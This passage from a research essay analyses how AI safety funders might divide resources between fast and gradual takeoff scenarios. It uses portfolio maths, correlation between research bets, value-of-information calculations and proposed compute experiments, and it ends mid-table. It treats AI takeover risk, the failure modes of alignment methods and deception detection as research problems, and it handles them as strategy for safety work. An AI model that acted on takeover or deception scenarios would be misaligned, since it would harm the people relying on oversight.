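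The value of preventing AI from seizing control depends on how good the future would be if it didn't. Forethought estimates that this future would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one, mainly because a rapid early takeoff makes it easier for a few people to take power. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. The estimated value then falls by 2045, mostly because authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence by that time.

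Expertise may also be most useful when time is short, and money when there is more time. People who already know the field can start work today, without the training that newcomers would need. Money is harder to use quickly, and Forethought doubts that projects for the 2027 world could absorb tens of billions of dollars. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would give it 2.1 to 6 times its present resources. In a slow takeoff, funders might also pay for large numbers of human-level AIs to do safety research under human control.

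Forethought concludes that experts who can work directly on preventing an AI takeover should focus on the earlier scenario, while funders should focus on one closer to 2035. It calls this a rough research note, and its estimates of the value of the future are guesses. But the distinction between money and expertise doesn't depend on those guesses, and it weakens the case for having everyone prepare for the same scenario.

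### Dividing 100 units of research

A funder with a lot of money doesn't have to choose a single scenario. Cotton-Barratt suggests a portfolio of separate efforts, because each additional unit of work on a problem tends to achieve less than the last. If nobody knows whether a problem will take one unit of work or a thousand, each tenfold increase in effort might add roughly the same chance of solving it. The value of the work is then proportional to the logarithm of the amount done, so the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to the total.

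Suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of 0.2 and a gradual one 0.8. The funder has 100 units of research to place, and other people supply 10 units for a fast takeoff and G units for a gradual one. If she puts x units into the fast case, the expected value is

0.2 × ln(10 + x) + 0.8 × ln(G + 100 − x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is highest when the next unit would be equally valuable in either place, which happens when 20% of all the work, including other people's, is for a fast takeoff. If others have already done so much for a gradual takeoff that she can't reach 20%, she should put everything into the fast one.

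| Others' work on a gradual takeoff | Her units for fast | Her units for gradual | Total for fast | Total for gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 86 | 24 | 96 |
| 100 | 32 | 68 | 42 | 168 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 1,000 |

The amount of research others do on each scenario can matter more than how likely the scenario is. For example, a funder with 100 units to allocate who gives a fast takeoff only a 10% chance should still put all 100 into preparing for it if others supply 1,000 units for a gradual one. A funder with the same budget who gives a fast takeoff an 80% chance should put only 86 units into it if others supply 10 units for each scenario.

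The funder therefore needs to know how much of industry's work will matter for very advanced AI. If industry supplies 1,000 units but only a tenth of them will matter, G is 100, and the funder should put 32 units into research for a fast takeoff instead of the 100 that would be right if all 1,000 counted.

Research that is useful at both speeds changes the answer just as much. Suppose half of every unit of research on a fast takeoff also counts toward a gradual one, with no transfer in the other direction. If others put 100 units into a gradual takeoff, the best amount to put into a fast one rises from 32 to 72. If success in a gradual takeoff were also worth more, that amount would fall. Without any transfer, applying Forethought's 50% figure to takeoff speed reduces the best amount from 32 to 20.

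The funder doesn't need to get the split exactly right. If others supply 100 units for a gradual takeoff, dividing her money equally achieves 97% of the greatest possible gain. Putting it all into the gradual scenario achieves 79%, and all into the fast one 68%.

Several funders who reason this way without talking to one another could still put too much into the fast case. If five of them have 100 units each and others supply 1,000 for a gradual takeoff, each would put everything into the fast case, for a total of 510 units, when together they should have aimed for 302. Ord thinks that professionals working on AI risk already hedge strongly against early AI, and may even be betting on it. A commenter on his essay disagrees, arguing that they do too little to buy time and too much research that could pay off only on long timelines. Delaney suggests measuring how much effort now goes to each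 timeline, which would help settle this disagreement. A similar count for takeoff speed would help any funder.

### Why someone indifferent to risk would still spread the money

The funder in the example cares only about expected results, and she spreads her money because each additional dollar spent on the best option achieves less. People often compare research funding to an investment portfolio, but investors diversify for a different reason. They accept a lower expected return to reduce the chance of a large loss.

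When others supply 10 units for each kind of takeoff, her first unit is worth four times as much if spent on the gradual case, because that case is four times as likely. She therefore puts the first 30 of her 100 units into the gradual case, which brings its total to 40, four times the total for the fast case. After that, she puts one unit in five into the fast case, so 14 of the remaining 70 go to the fast case and 56 to the gradual one.

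If she had only 10 units, she would put them all into the gradual case. The reasoning is the same as in the usual argument for giving to a single charity, which *Philanthropic diversification* traces to the economist Steven Landsburg. If a donor's first dollar does the most good at one charity, the second should go there too, unless the gift is large enough, or the charity small enough, for returns to diminish. *The one charity theorem* makes a similar exception for small recipients.

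In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), Scott distinguishes two reasons for a group to diversify, "disaster aversion" and "low-hanging fruit." Low-hanging fruit is enough to justify the split in the example, but it doesn't ensure that the funder's projects will succeed in different circumstances, which the proposal to spread bets across open questions also requires.

The field as a whole can also be diversified even if few people in it diversify their own work. Delaney thinks people at leading AI companies and in key government roles should focus on very short timelines, and school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities. He tentatively puts the best overall focus at around the 30th percentile, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving, partly because switching from short-timeline to long-timeline work as evidence comes in is easier than the reverse.

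### Where the logarithm misleads

These allocations depend heavily on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that returns are reasonably approximated by a logarithm in fields with many different problems. For example, the United States approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while spending on drug research grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. He attributes this pattern to problems varying in difficulty over several orders of magnitude. Once researchers have solved the easy ones, each doubling of total work solves about the same number of new problems.

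Cotton-Barratt expects the approximation to fail near the beginning and end of a field. In one of his simulations, researchers work on 100 problems at once, each 5% harder than the last. Doubling the total work from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduces the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, rather than the 2 that the approximation predicts. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's study, which found roughly square-root returns in new fields, though it measured progress by counting first-rate contributors, which may be a poor measure.

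The right curve for AI safety is unknown, and much of the field is new. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy treats the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default but has used a flatter curve for GiveWell, which recommends charities. The table shows the allocation under each curve, again assuming that a fast takeoff has a probability of 0.2 and that others contribute 10 units to preparing for it.

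| Curve | Fall in the next unit's value when total work doubles | Units for fast if others supply 10 for gradual | If others supply 100 | If others supply 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 50% | 14 | 32 | 100 |
| Square root | 29% | 0 | 2 | 55 |
| Curve used for GiveWell | 23% | 0 | 0 | 17 |

When returns diminish more slowly, the odds of each scenario matter more and other people's effort matters less. The argument for preparing for an unlikely fast takeoff because it is neglected therefore depends on returns diminishing rapidly. For some kinds of work, they may hardly diminish. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, where each load costs about the same. It also notes that some problems might be impossible to solve, in which case work on them has no value.

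Thresholds cause a different kind of error. The Global Priorities Project describes a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a routine part that takes 1,000 units. Nobody can complete the task with fewer than 1,000 units, so the logarithm overstates the value of early work. A research team might similarly need several specialists, a few years of secure funding and access to large AI models before it produces anything useful.

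Suppose work on a fast takeoff achieves nothing until it reaches a total of 50 units. If others supply 100 units for a gradual takeoff and 10 for a fast one, a funder who assumes logarithmic returns would add 32 to the fast case. That brings its total to only 42, so the money achieves nothing. The funder should put in either at least 40 or nothing. Brian Tomasik notes that the first money given to a new project can be far more valuable than later donations because it determines whether the project gets started. For the same reason, a funder who can't reach the threshold alone may do better to find partners before spending anything on the fast case.

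## When open questions can be left unanswered before acting

So far, the funder has faced one open question with two possible answers. In practice, she also doesn't know when advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to align, or how much it will resemble today's systems.

Krakovna (2017) argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* that the field can act before its open questions are answered. If research teams work under different assumptions, some of their work will turn out to be useless, but it is more likely that at least some of them are right. For example, a team that expects future AI to work much like present AI can run experiments on present systems, while a team that doesn't can try to derive safety properties from first principles. Teams also disagree about whether to specify an AI's values or have it learn them from people, and about whether AI will be a single agent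 or a set of separately trained parts that can check one another.

Krakovna judges a line of research by whether it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She considered the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, quite useful by that standard, despite the controversy about it, because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

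If this is right, a funder can leave the questions open and back several answers to each. The usual condition, that the questions must not be strongly correlated, is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others, because correlation between bets and correlation between answers have different effects.

### When bets fail together

Suppose two projects each have a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

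30% + 30% − the chance that both succeed.

| Relationship between the two projects | Both succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| They never succeed together | 0% | 60% |
| Independent | 9% | 51% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 19.5% | 40.5% |
| They always succeed or fail together | 30% | 30% |

A project aimed at a fast takeoff and one aimed at a gradual takeoff can match the top row. If each kind of takeoff has a 50% chance, and each project has a 60% chance of success in its own kind and none in the other, then each project has a 30% chance of success and they can't both succeed.

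The expected number of successes is 0.6 in every row. Correlation matters here only because a second success adds less than the first. If the projects solved separate problems, and each solution did as much good alone as with the other, a funder who cared only about expected results could ignore the correlation. If she needed both to succeed, she would want them correlated. For example, a method for detecting deception in an AI might be of little use without a method for removing it. The chance that both succeed is 9% if the projects are independent and 30% if they always succeed together.

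Most of the danger comes from assumptions that many projects share. Suppose ten projects all assume that future AI will resemble today's language models, which has a 50% chance of being true. If each project has a 60% chance of success when the assumption is true and none when it is false, each has a 30% chance overall. The correlation between any two projects is only about 0.43, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 50%, compared with 97% if they were independent. Adding a hundred more projects of the same kind would hardly raise it. Adding one project that works only if future AI does *not* resemble today's, with a 30% chance of success in that case, would raise it to 65%. That project would improve the portfolio far more than another of the same kind, even though its overall chance of success is only 15%, half that of any existing project.

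*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies similar reasoning to safety methods used together on one AI system. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favour a method with a higher failure rate, provided that it fails under different conditions from the rest.

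One paper compared seven alignment techniques, including debate and training on people's ratings, with seven conditions that could make them fail. It tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation. One of the conditions is an extreme or discontinuous rise in AI ability, because a technique might work up to a certain level and fail beyond it. A sharp takeoff could therefore defeat several techniques at once. A funder who backs five techniques that all depend on ability rising slowly enough is less diversified than she may think.

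The leading AI companies may have the same problem. Reed (2026) describes their plans for controlling superintelligence as broadly similar, in the introduction to an interview with Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. Irving thinks the plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. If the shared plan is wrong, having several companies follow it offers little protection. Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, is instead pursuing a portfolio of neglected research bets.

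Counting projects is therefore a poor way to measure how diversified a portfolio is. It would be more useful to list the conditions that would make each project useless, then count how many projects share each condition. The people choosing the projects may also share assumptions. Krakovna mentions awarding grants by lottery among proposals that pass a quality check, which would at least stop a panel's shared views from deciding every grant.

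### When answers come together

The correlation between answers is a fact about the world, and the funder's choice of what to back doesn't change it. Suppose takeoff is equally likely to be fast or gradual, and alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy.

| World | If the answers are independent | If the correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, hard alignment | 25% | 40% |
| Gradual takeoff, easy alignment | 25% | 40% |
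| Fast takeoff, easy alignment | 25% | 10% |
| Gradual takeoff, hard alignment | 25% | 10% |

If fast takeoff and hard alignment have a correlation of 0.6, a project that is useful only when takeoff is gradual and alignment is hard has 60% less expected value than it would if the two were independent. Learning the answer to either question also changes the odds on the other. For example, if the funder learns that takeoff will be fast, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 80%.

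Projects that seem unrelated can still be correlated bets if they depend on questions whose answers are correlated. Suppose the funder backs one project that is useful in any fast takeoff and another that is useful whenever alignment is hard. If the answers are independent, at least one project is useful 75% of the time. If their correlation is 0.6, this falls to 60%, because a gradual takeoff with easy alignment, where neither project is useful, becomes more likely. She might not need to hedge against that case, since it is the one in which industry is most likely to solve the problem by itself.

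The funder doesn't need to find out which answers are true. If the questions are correlated, she needs a rough probability for each combination of answers instead of a separate probability for each answer. A strong correlation can even make hedging easier. If it were perfect, only two of the four combinations would be possible, and two well-chosen projects would cover both. She can therefore leave the questions open even when they are strongly correlated, as long as she doesn't treat them separately.

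Takeoff speed and success at alignment are probably correlated. Bergal, in *takeaways from safety by default interviews*, quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, one of several relatively optimistic people interviewed, as calling slow takeoff "definitely a crux". Shah thinks something is quite likely to go wrong if takeoff is fast. The technical problem of alignment could still be equally hard at either speed, with a fast takeoff being riskier because researchers get fewer attempts at it. In that case more time would help a great deal, but it would help less if the systems that improve fastest are also the hardest to understand.

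A commenter on *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* adds the timeline as a third question, and considers the outlook very poor if timelines are short, takeoff is hard and alignment doesn't happen by default. People who focus on that case may be drawn to plans with serious drawbacks, such as having one trustworthy project win the race. But if any one of those three conditions doesn't hold, the commenter's intuition is that more cooperative plans, which fail less badly, do better.

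That would cover seven of the eight combinations. If each answer has a 50% chance and all three are independent, cooperative plans are best 87.5% of the time, and the funder could reasonably choose them without learning more. But suppose the answers have a 60% chance of being linked, so that all three are good or all three are bad with equal probability, and are otherwise independent. Cooperative plans are then best only 65% of the time. The intuition may be wrong, but the example shows how correlation can make an otherwise unimportant question matter.

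### Projects that need several answers at once

Independence doesn't help much if a project works only when several assumptions are all true. With three independent assumptions that each have a 50% chance of being true, the project is useful 12.5% of the time. With five that each have an 80% chance, it is useful 33% of the time. Positive correlation between the assumptions can help such a project. If a fast takeoff and hard alignment each have a 50% chance, a project that needs both has a 25% chance of being useful if they are independent and a 40% chance if their correlation is 0.6.

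Covering every possibility also becomes much harder. To cover both answers to ten yes-or-no questions, a funder needs 20 projects if each depends on the answer to only one question, but 1,024 if each needs a particular answer to all ten. The three disagreements above, about whether future AI will resemble today's, whether AI should learn its values and whether it will have separate parts, give eight combinations. Krakovna lists a fourth, about how abstractly to approach a problem, which makes at least 16.

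Both projects the funder is considering depend on more than takeoff speed. The paper method works only if the eventual AI is the kind of system that the theory describes. Studying yearly failures helps only if serious failures show up in weaker systems first, and they might not. If each of these assumptions has a 50% chance of being true, independently of takeoff speed, each project misses half of the cases in which its kind of takeoff occurs. Together they cover only half of the possibilities, however likely each kind of takeoff is. The funder could improve the portfolio by finding a version of either project that depends on fewer assumptions.

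At the other extreme, the funder may have an option that is best in every world. Making safe AI cheaper to build might be one. If it would do more good than anything else she could fund, whether takeoff is fast or gradual, she should fund it regardless of how likely each is or what else correlates with takeoff speed.

### Whether an early arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely

A funder could hedge takeoff speed and the timeline separately if they were independent, but Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) explains why they probably aren't, and why people disagree about the direction of the correlation.

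If AGI is easy to develop, it arrives early and takeoff is also fast, because the gap between Davidson's two endpoints can't be very large. Those endpoints are AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His central estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take about 10³⁶ calculations, and he gave takeoff about a 25% chance of lasting less than a year. When he lowered the requirement to about 10³¹, that chance rose to about 40%.

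But if the difficulty of AGI is fixed, a wider gap means that AI capable of speeding up research comes earlier, which brings AGI forward. A slower takeoff then goes with an earlier arrival. When Davidson experimented with the model, shortening takeoff by two years delayed its end by three years.

The table applies that exchange rate to invented dates for an easy case and a hard one.

| Difficulty of AGI | Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | AGI arrives | Takeoff lasts |
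|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Wide | 2030 | 3 years |
| Easy | Narrow | 2033 | 1 year |
| Hard | Wide | 2045 | 7 years |
| Hard | Narrow | 2048 | 5 years |

For a known level of AGI difficulty, an earlier arrival goes with a slower takeoff. When the difficulty is unknown, an earlier arrival mostly goes with a faster takeoff, since takeoff lasts an average of two years in the two early rows and six in the two late rows. Across the four rows, the correlation between a later arrival and a longer takeoff is about 0.8. It would be about −0.5 if the hard case came only two years later than the easy one, with takeoffs only one year longer.

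People can therefore agree about how AI works and still disagree about the sign of the correlation, because they are uncertain about different things. Davidson's uncertainty about the difficulty of AGI spanned many orders of magnitude, which suggests that early arrival and fast takeoff go together overall. As researchers learn how difficult AGI is, more of the remaining uncertainty will be about the gap, and the correlation could reverse, so that an early arrival would suggest a slower takeoff.

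The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also finds that takeoff is more likely to be fast if it starts early. The model simulates AI progress many times with different inputs. Progress after full automation accelerates at least as sharply as in the group's earlier *AI 2027* model in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of runs where AI becomes a superhuman programmer in 2027. Acceleration this sharp means that each doubling of research speed takes at most about 70% as long as the one before, even if only the AI's research judgement improves.

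This is a substantial difference, but 65% of the early runs still accelerate less sharply than that. Some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after AI masters programming, which links the date to the speed. But part of the correlation comes from the modellers' assumption that AI's programming and research judgement tend to improve quickly or slowly together, so the model can't be evidence for that link.

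Kokotajlo, one of those designers, isn't sure the model has the direction right. If AI takes longer to arrive, companies will have far more computing power by then, and the first methods to succeed may use it very inefficiently. AI could then improve extremely fast just by finding better methods.

Other features of the model also make its correlation fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and that the one controlling whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last could move the date of fully automated programming from 2028 to 2049. If one uncertain parameter can move the date that much, the measured correlation could depend heavily on the range the modellers chose for it.

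Comparing people's forecasts is even less reliable. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, thinks people with the shortest timelines are disproportionately likely to mean a milder form of AGI, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer. For example, two people could both expect an AI that does most office work in 2028, one that can do any scientist's job in 2032, and superintelligence in 2033. If one calls the first system AGI and the other calls the second AGI, one will forecast early AGI with a slow takeoff and the other late AGI with a fast takeoff, even though they expect the same events on the same dates.

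An early arrival of AI seems somewhat more likely to come with a fast takeoff than with a slow one. A funder who becomes convinced that AI will arrive early should therefore take a fast takeoff more seriously, but she shouldn't treat the two as equivalent. She would be badly exposed if she backed only projects for a late, gradual takeoff and the correlation is real, or if she assumed that every early arrival is fast and there is no correlation.

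### Why bringing AI forward might not slow takeoff

The opposite view matters because it could justify building AI sooner. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the best case its two authors could make for OpenAI's strategy, though neither fully accepts it. They argue that coordination is easier while there are only a few leading companies, all of them Western and most of them willing to take AI risk seriously. They also argue that there is less "compute overhang" (computing power that developers could suddenly put to use), which makes sudden jumps less likely.

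They add that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems and governments tend to respond to dangers they can see. Reaching takeoff sooner could therefore be worthwhile if it made takeoff last longer.

One commenter guesses that a pause today would gain six months at the present level of AI and lose three months at a more advanced level. On those figures, the pause is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months now. Another commenter thinks takeoff time is ten times as valuable for alignment research. If so, the pause would lose five times as much research value as it gains. These figures are guesses, but anyone deciding whether to pause would need to estimate the same quantities.

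A third commenter objects that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because how fast takeoff happens depends mostly on the technology. The argument about coordination is also weaker now, because openly available models are so close behind the best closed ones that an agreement among a few companies would control less of the field than it once might have.

Even if early takeoffs tend to be slower, making AI arrive earlier need not make takeoff slower. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* makes this point by dividing AI capability into contributions from spending, hardware and software. In the model, takeoff begins when the total reaches a fixed level. If companies reach that level sooner by spending more, they will have used fewer of the available software improvements, leaving more for AI to find during takeoff.

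Suppose takeoff starts at 10 points of capability and, leaving hardware aside, spending could supply up to 4 points and software up to 12. If spending has supplied 1 point by then, software has supplied 9 and can still add 3. If spending has supplied 3, software has supplied 7 and can still add 5. Total capability is the same, but in the second case more of the remaining improvement is in software, which can change much faster than spending. A larger training run also requires a larger computer, which can run more AI researchers after training.

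In the model, using up the room for more spending three times as fast before takeoff raises the maximum takeoff speed from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. The author calls such figures illustrative and says that, after 33 hours of work, the post could still be wrong in important ways. One commenter points out that the model treats the room for more spending as fixed, but it grows as the world makes more chips, so the model probably understates the benefits of spending more now.

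The model is too simple to settle the policy, and by the same reasoning, a pause that mainly stopped software research could also make takeoff faster. But the model's main point doesn't depend on the numbers. A funder can use the correlation between date and speed to decide which research is likely to be useful, whatever causes the correlation. To decide whether to bring AI forward or delay it, she needs to know how changing the date would affect the speed, which could depend entirely on how the date is changed.

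### Choices that nobody can split

A funder can support research for both fast and gradual takeoffs, but a government can't both stop frontier training this year and let it continue. The world can likewise follow only one schedule for AI development, and the proposals conflict. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under this plan, as Gan (2026) describes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. By contrast, Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads a recent paper by Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing, and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

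People may be able to choose between such policies without settling every question. A commenter on the case for short timelines imagines two worlds. In one, technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 1% if companies hold back and 0% if they accelerate. In the other, unused computing power and money strongly affect the speed of takeoff and alignment is merely tricky, so accelerating raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the worlds are equally likely, accelerating gives a 25% chance of survival, compared with 3% for holding back. On these figures, accelerating is better unless the first world is more than about 98% likely, so there is little need to estimate its probability precisely.

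That conclusion depends on the numbers. If holding back gave humanity a 30% chance in the first world instead of 1%, it would be the better policy whenever that world was more than 60% likely. Many informed people would disagree about whether it is that likely, and a society that chose the wrong policy couldn't switch to the other one afterward.

A compromise between mutually exclusive policies may not work as a hedge. In Gan's model, AI at full speed goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts in 18 months. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three, and three quarters of the risk comes in those last three months. A government that uses up its public support on an early pause might not be able to pause again when the risk is highest. A government that waits might act too late, because the most dangerous stage is so short.

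An agreement to pause also becomes harder to maintain over time. If each country's computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that secretly breaks the agreement can advance faster, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader when the pause begins, but only 5.7 months two years later. After 18.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan would last more than three times that long. These figures depend on assumed costs and national interests, and Gan presents them as a scenario rather than an estimate.

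A pause can't be partly adopted, but a funder can pay for research that makes one more workable. In the same example, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation from 18.9 months to 31.8, while doubling it prevents cooperation from starting. Research on cheaper monitoring would be useful to governments whether they pause early or late, and if nobody ever pauses, the funder loses only the cost of the research. Dung and Mai make a similar case for keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case current methods stop working.

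Such preparations still have to be ready in time. If inspectors need three years to develop a reliable way of checking data centres and takeoff lasts 18 months, they must start well before takeoff begins, while its speed is still unknown.

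## How research shows which bets to keep

A funder who has spread her money across several projects can expand some and close others as evidence comes in. Producing that evidence also costs money, so she needs some idea of what it is worth.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a funder can support only one of two projects. The first does 100 units of good if takeoff is fast and none if it is gradual. The second does 60 units of good if takeoff is gradual and none if it is fast. She gives fast takeoff a probability of 0.3 and gradual takeoff 0.7, so the first project has an expected value of 30 units and the second 42. Without more information, she should choose the second.

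If she could learn the answer before choosing, she would always fund the project that pays. Her expected payoff would be

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72.

The difference of 30 is the value of information, which is how much more she expects to gain by choosing after she learns something rather than before. She should give up at most 30 for a perfect answer.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever kind of takeoff is coming, and she follows its result.

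| Actual takeoff | Result of the study | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 0.24 | 100 |
| Fast | Gradual | 0.06 | 0 |
| Gradual | Fast | 0.14 | 0 |
| Gradual | Gradual | 0.56 | 60 |

Her expected payoff is 57.6, so the study is worth 15.6. A study that is right 90% of the time is worth 22.8, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth only 1.2.

A study that is right less than about 58% of the time can't help her choose between the projects. She should switch to the first project only if the probability of a fast takeoff rises above 37.5%, where the two projects are equally good. A "fast" result from a study that is right 58% of the time raises that probability from 30% to 37%, so she would fund the second project whatever the result.

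The study's value also depends on how sure she already is. If she starts with a 10% probability of fast takeoff, a "fast" result from the 80% study raises it only to 31%, which isn't enough to change her choice. But two such studies that err independently are worth about 4 together, because two "fast" results would raise her probability to 64%, enough to change her choice. A funder who considers each study separately could turn down studies that are worth buying together.

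Fewer studies are completely worthless to a funder who can divide her money, because almost any change in the probabilities slightly changes the best split. Small changes still matter little, because a wide range of splits does nearly as well as the best one.

### When the answer comes too late

The calculation so far assumes that she gets the answer in time to use it. If takeoff is fast, the clearest evidence may come after it is too late to start the first project. If this happens in half of all fast takeoffs, perfect information raises her expected payoff to 57 instead of 72. If it happens in all of them, perfect information leaves her expected payoff at 42.

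Chan and colleagues similarly want governments to prepare plans in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, and some safeguards take years to establish. Forethought also recommends watching for early signs, but with strong technical safeguards already in place before companies automate AI research.

A funder can prepare by keeping a small team at work on the first project. Suppose this takes a tenth of her money, which reduces the payoff from the gradual-takeoff project from 60 to 54. If takeoff turns out to be fast, the team can expand at once and deliver 80, while a team that starts from nothing would be too late. With a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, her expected payoff is

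0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 54 = 61.8

compared with 42 if she has no team. The team costs her 6 if takeoff is gradual, or 4.2 on average.

Her best course depends on her probability of a fast takeoff and on how often the answer would reach the team in time. The table assumes that the team achieves nothing if the answer comes too late.

| Fast takeoffs in which the answer comes in time | Fund only the gradual project | Keep a small team for the fast project | Put everything into the fast project |
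|---|---|---|---|
| All | Below 7% | 7% to 73% | Above 73% |
| Half | Below 13% | 13% to 47% | Above 47% |
| One in ten | Below 37.5% | Never | Above 37.5% |

In the top row, she should keep the team until the evidence against a fast takeoff is strong, because closing a necessary team loses 80, while keeping an unnecessary one loses only 6. One "gradual" result from a study that is right 80% of the time lowers her probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to about 10%, which isn't low enough to justify closing the team. A second, independent "gradual" result lowers it to under 3%, which is low enough. In the middle row, one result would be enough to justify closing it.

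The same reasoning doesn't justify keeping a team that could never expand in time, as the bottom row shows. It also can't justify a team for every unlikely scenario, since ten teams at a tenth of the budget each would leave nothing for the likely one. The case is strongest for work that takes years to start, would matter a lot if needed, and has no other funder. A team can be too small to achieve anything, and it costs money every year the question stays open.

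### Working on the question directly

Some research on takeoff speed needs no laboratory, such as writing the most plausible detailed scenario for a fast takeoff and for a gradual one, with figures for each step. The writer has to decide how much more efficient hardware and software become as companies invest more, which uses of AI can spread without waiting for people, and how much affordable computing power would be enough for AI that transforms the economy. Some scenarios will be inconsistent, and economic models help to find the contradictions. For example, a very slow takeoff is relatively hard to combine with the arrival of economy-transforming AI in the next few decades.

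People on each side can also say in advance which results would change their minds. If those who expect a fast takeoff give a result an 80% chance and those who expect a gradual one give it 20%, observing it is as informative as the 80% study in the example. If they give it 90% and 80%, observing it is hardly informative. Growing use of AI inside AI companies is weak evidence for this reason, since nearly everyone expects it. Forecasters can estimate the results of experiments that nobody can run yet, though forecasts are a poor substitute for data.

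### Experiments on algorithms and computing power

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that theory and messy historical data have already yielded much of what they can. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power. Without random assignment, the best researchers might get the most computing power, which would make it look more important than it is.

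Their simplest model suggests how large a difference would matter. To find out whether software could drive an explosion on fixed hardware, they reduce r, the returns to research effort, by the percentage that 1% more computing power adds to that effort. If it adds 0.5%, r falls by half. Assume also that doubling both researchers and chips would double the pace of progress. The results of an experiment in which one group gets four times as much computing power as another then have these implications:

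- If the better-equipped group makes less than 26% more progress, even an r of 1.2 stays above 1 after the reduction. Research for a fast takeoff should grow.
- If it makes more than 93% more progress, even an r of 1.9 falls below 1, and research for a fast takeoff should shrink.
- Between those figures, the answer depends on r, for which 1.2 and 1.9 are the lowest and highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

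These thresholds are only as reliable as the model. Four times the computing power is a small change next to a thousandfold increase in the workforce, and researchers might run short of chips only at the larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI workers instead of people. That would also test the kind of workforce that matters in a takeoff, though only with today's AI.

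Another experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in much larger ones. If their benefits carry over easily, researchers can make progress with small experiments, and the fast-takeoff bet should grow. It should shrink if researchers can find the important improvements only at large scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) also describes small tests in which the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing power. Both results are reasons to make the fast-takeoff bet somewhat smaller, but neither covers algorithms that researchers might find by looking for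 ones that work well at small scale.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. To find out, researchers could train models with old algorithms on new data, and with new algorithms on old data, then compare the gains. Ho and Whitfill say a software-driven explosion could be less likely if data accounts for most of the progress. That result should shrink the fast-takeoff bet, by an amount that depends on where the data comes from. Cunningham and colleagues note that filtering pretraining text seems to give a one-time boost, but AI might be able to design much of the material for later training by itself. An experiment that only separates data from algorithms would not distinguish between these two sources of better data.

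An easier check is to look at where past software progress came from. If most of it came from companies with a lot of computing power, chips are probably the scarce input, which favours a smaller bet on a fast takeoff. If it came repeatedly from the same few researchers, talent is probably scarcer, which favours a larger bet because AI might be able to multiply talent. The two explanations are hard to separate when the best researchers work at the richest companies.

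A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post would rather study what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as needing too many examples, failing in unfamiliar situations or being unable to keep learning on the job. Rapid improvement on these would favour the fast-takeoff bet, and little improvement would favour the gradual one. This work would complement the experiments on computing power, because a software-driven explosion requires both full automation and research experiments that don't need too much computing power.

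Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the question. Testing an algorithm at the scale of the largest training runs takes as much computing power as one of those runs, so very few organisations could do it. A funder could pay for the small experiments herself but would need a company's cooperation to run the largest.

### Figures that only companies have

Companies could also publish figures they already collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for three in particular.

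| Figure | Result favouring a larger fast-takeoff bet | Result favouring a smaller one |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Rapid at small scale as well as large | Rapid only in the largest training runs |
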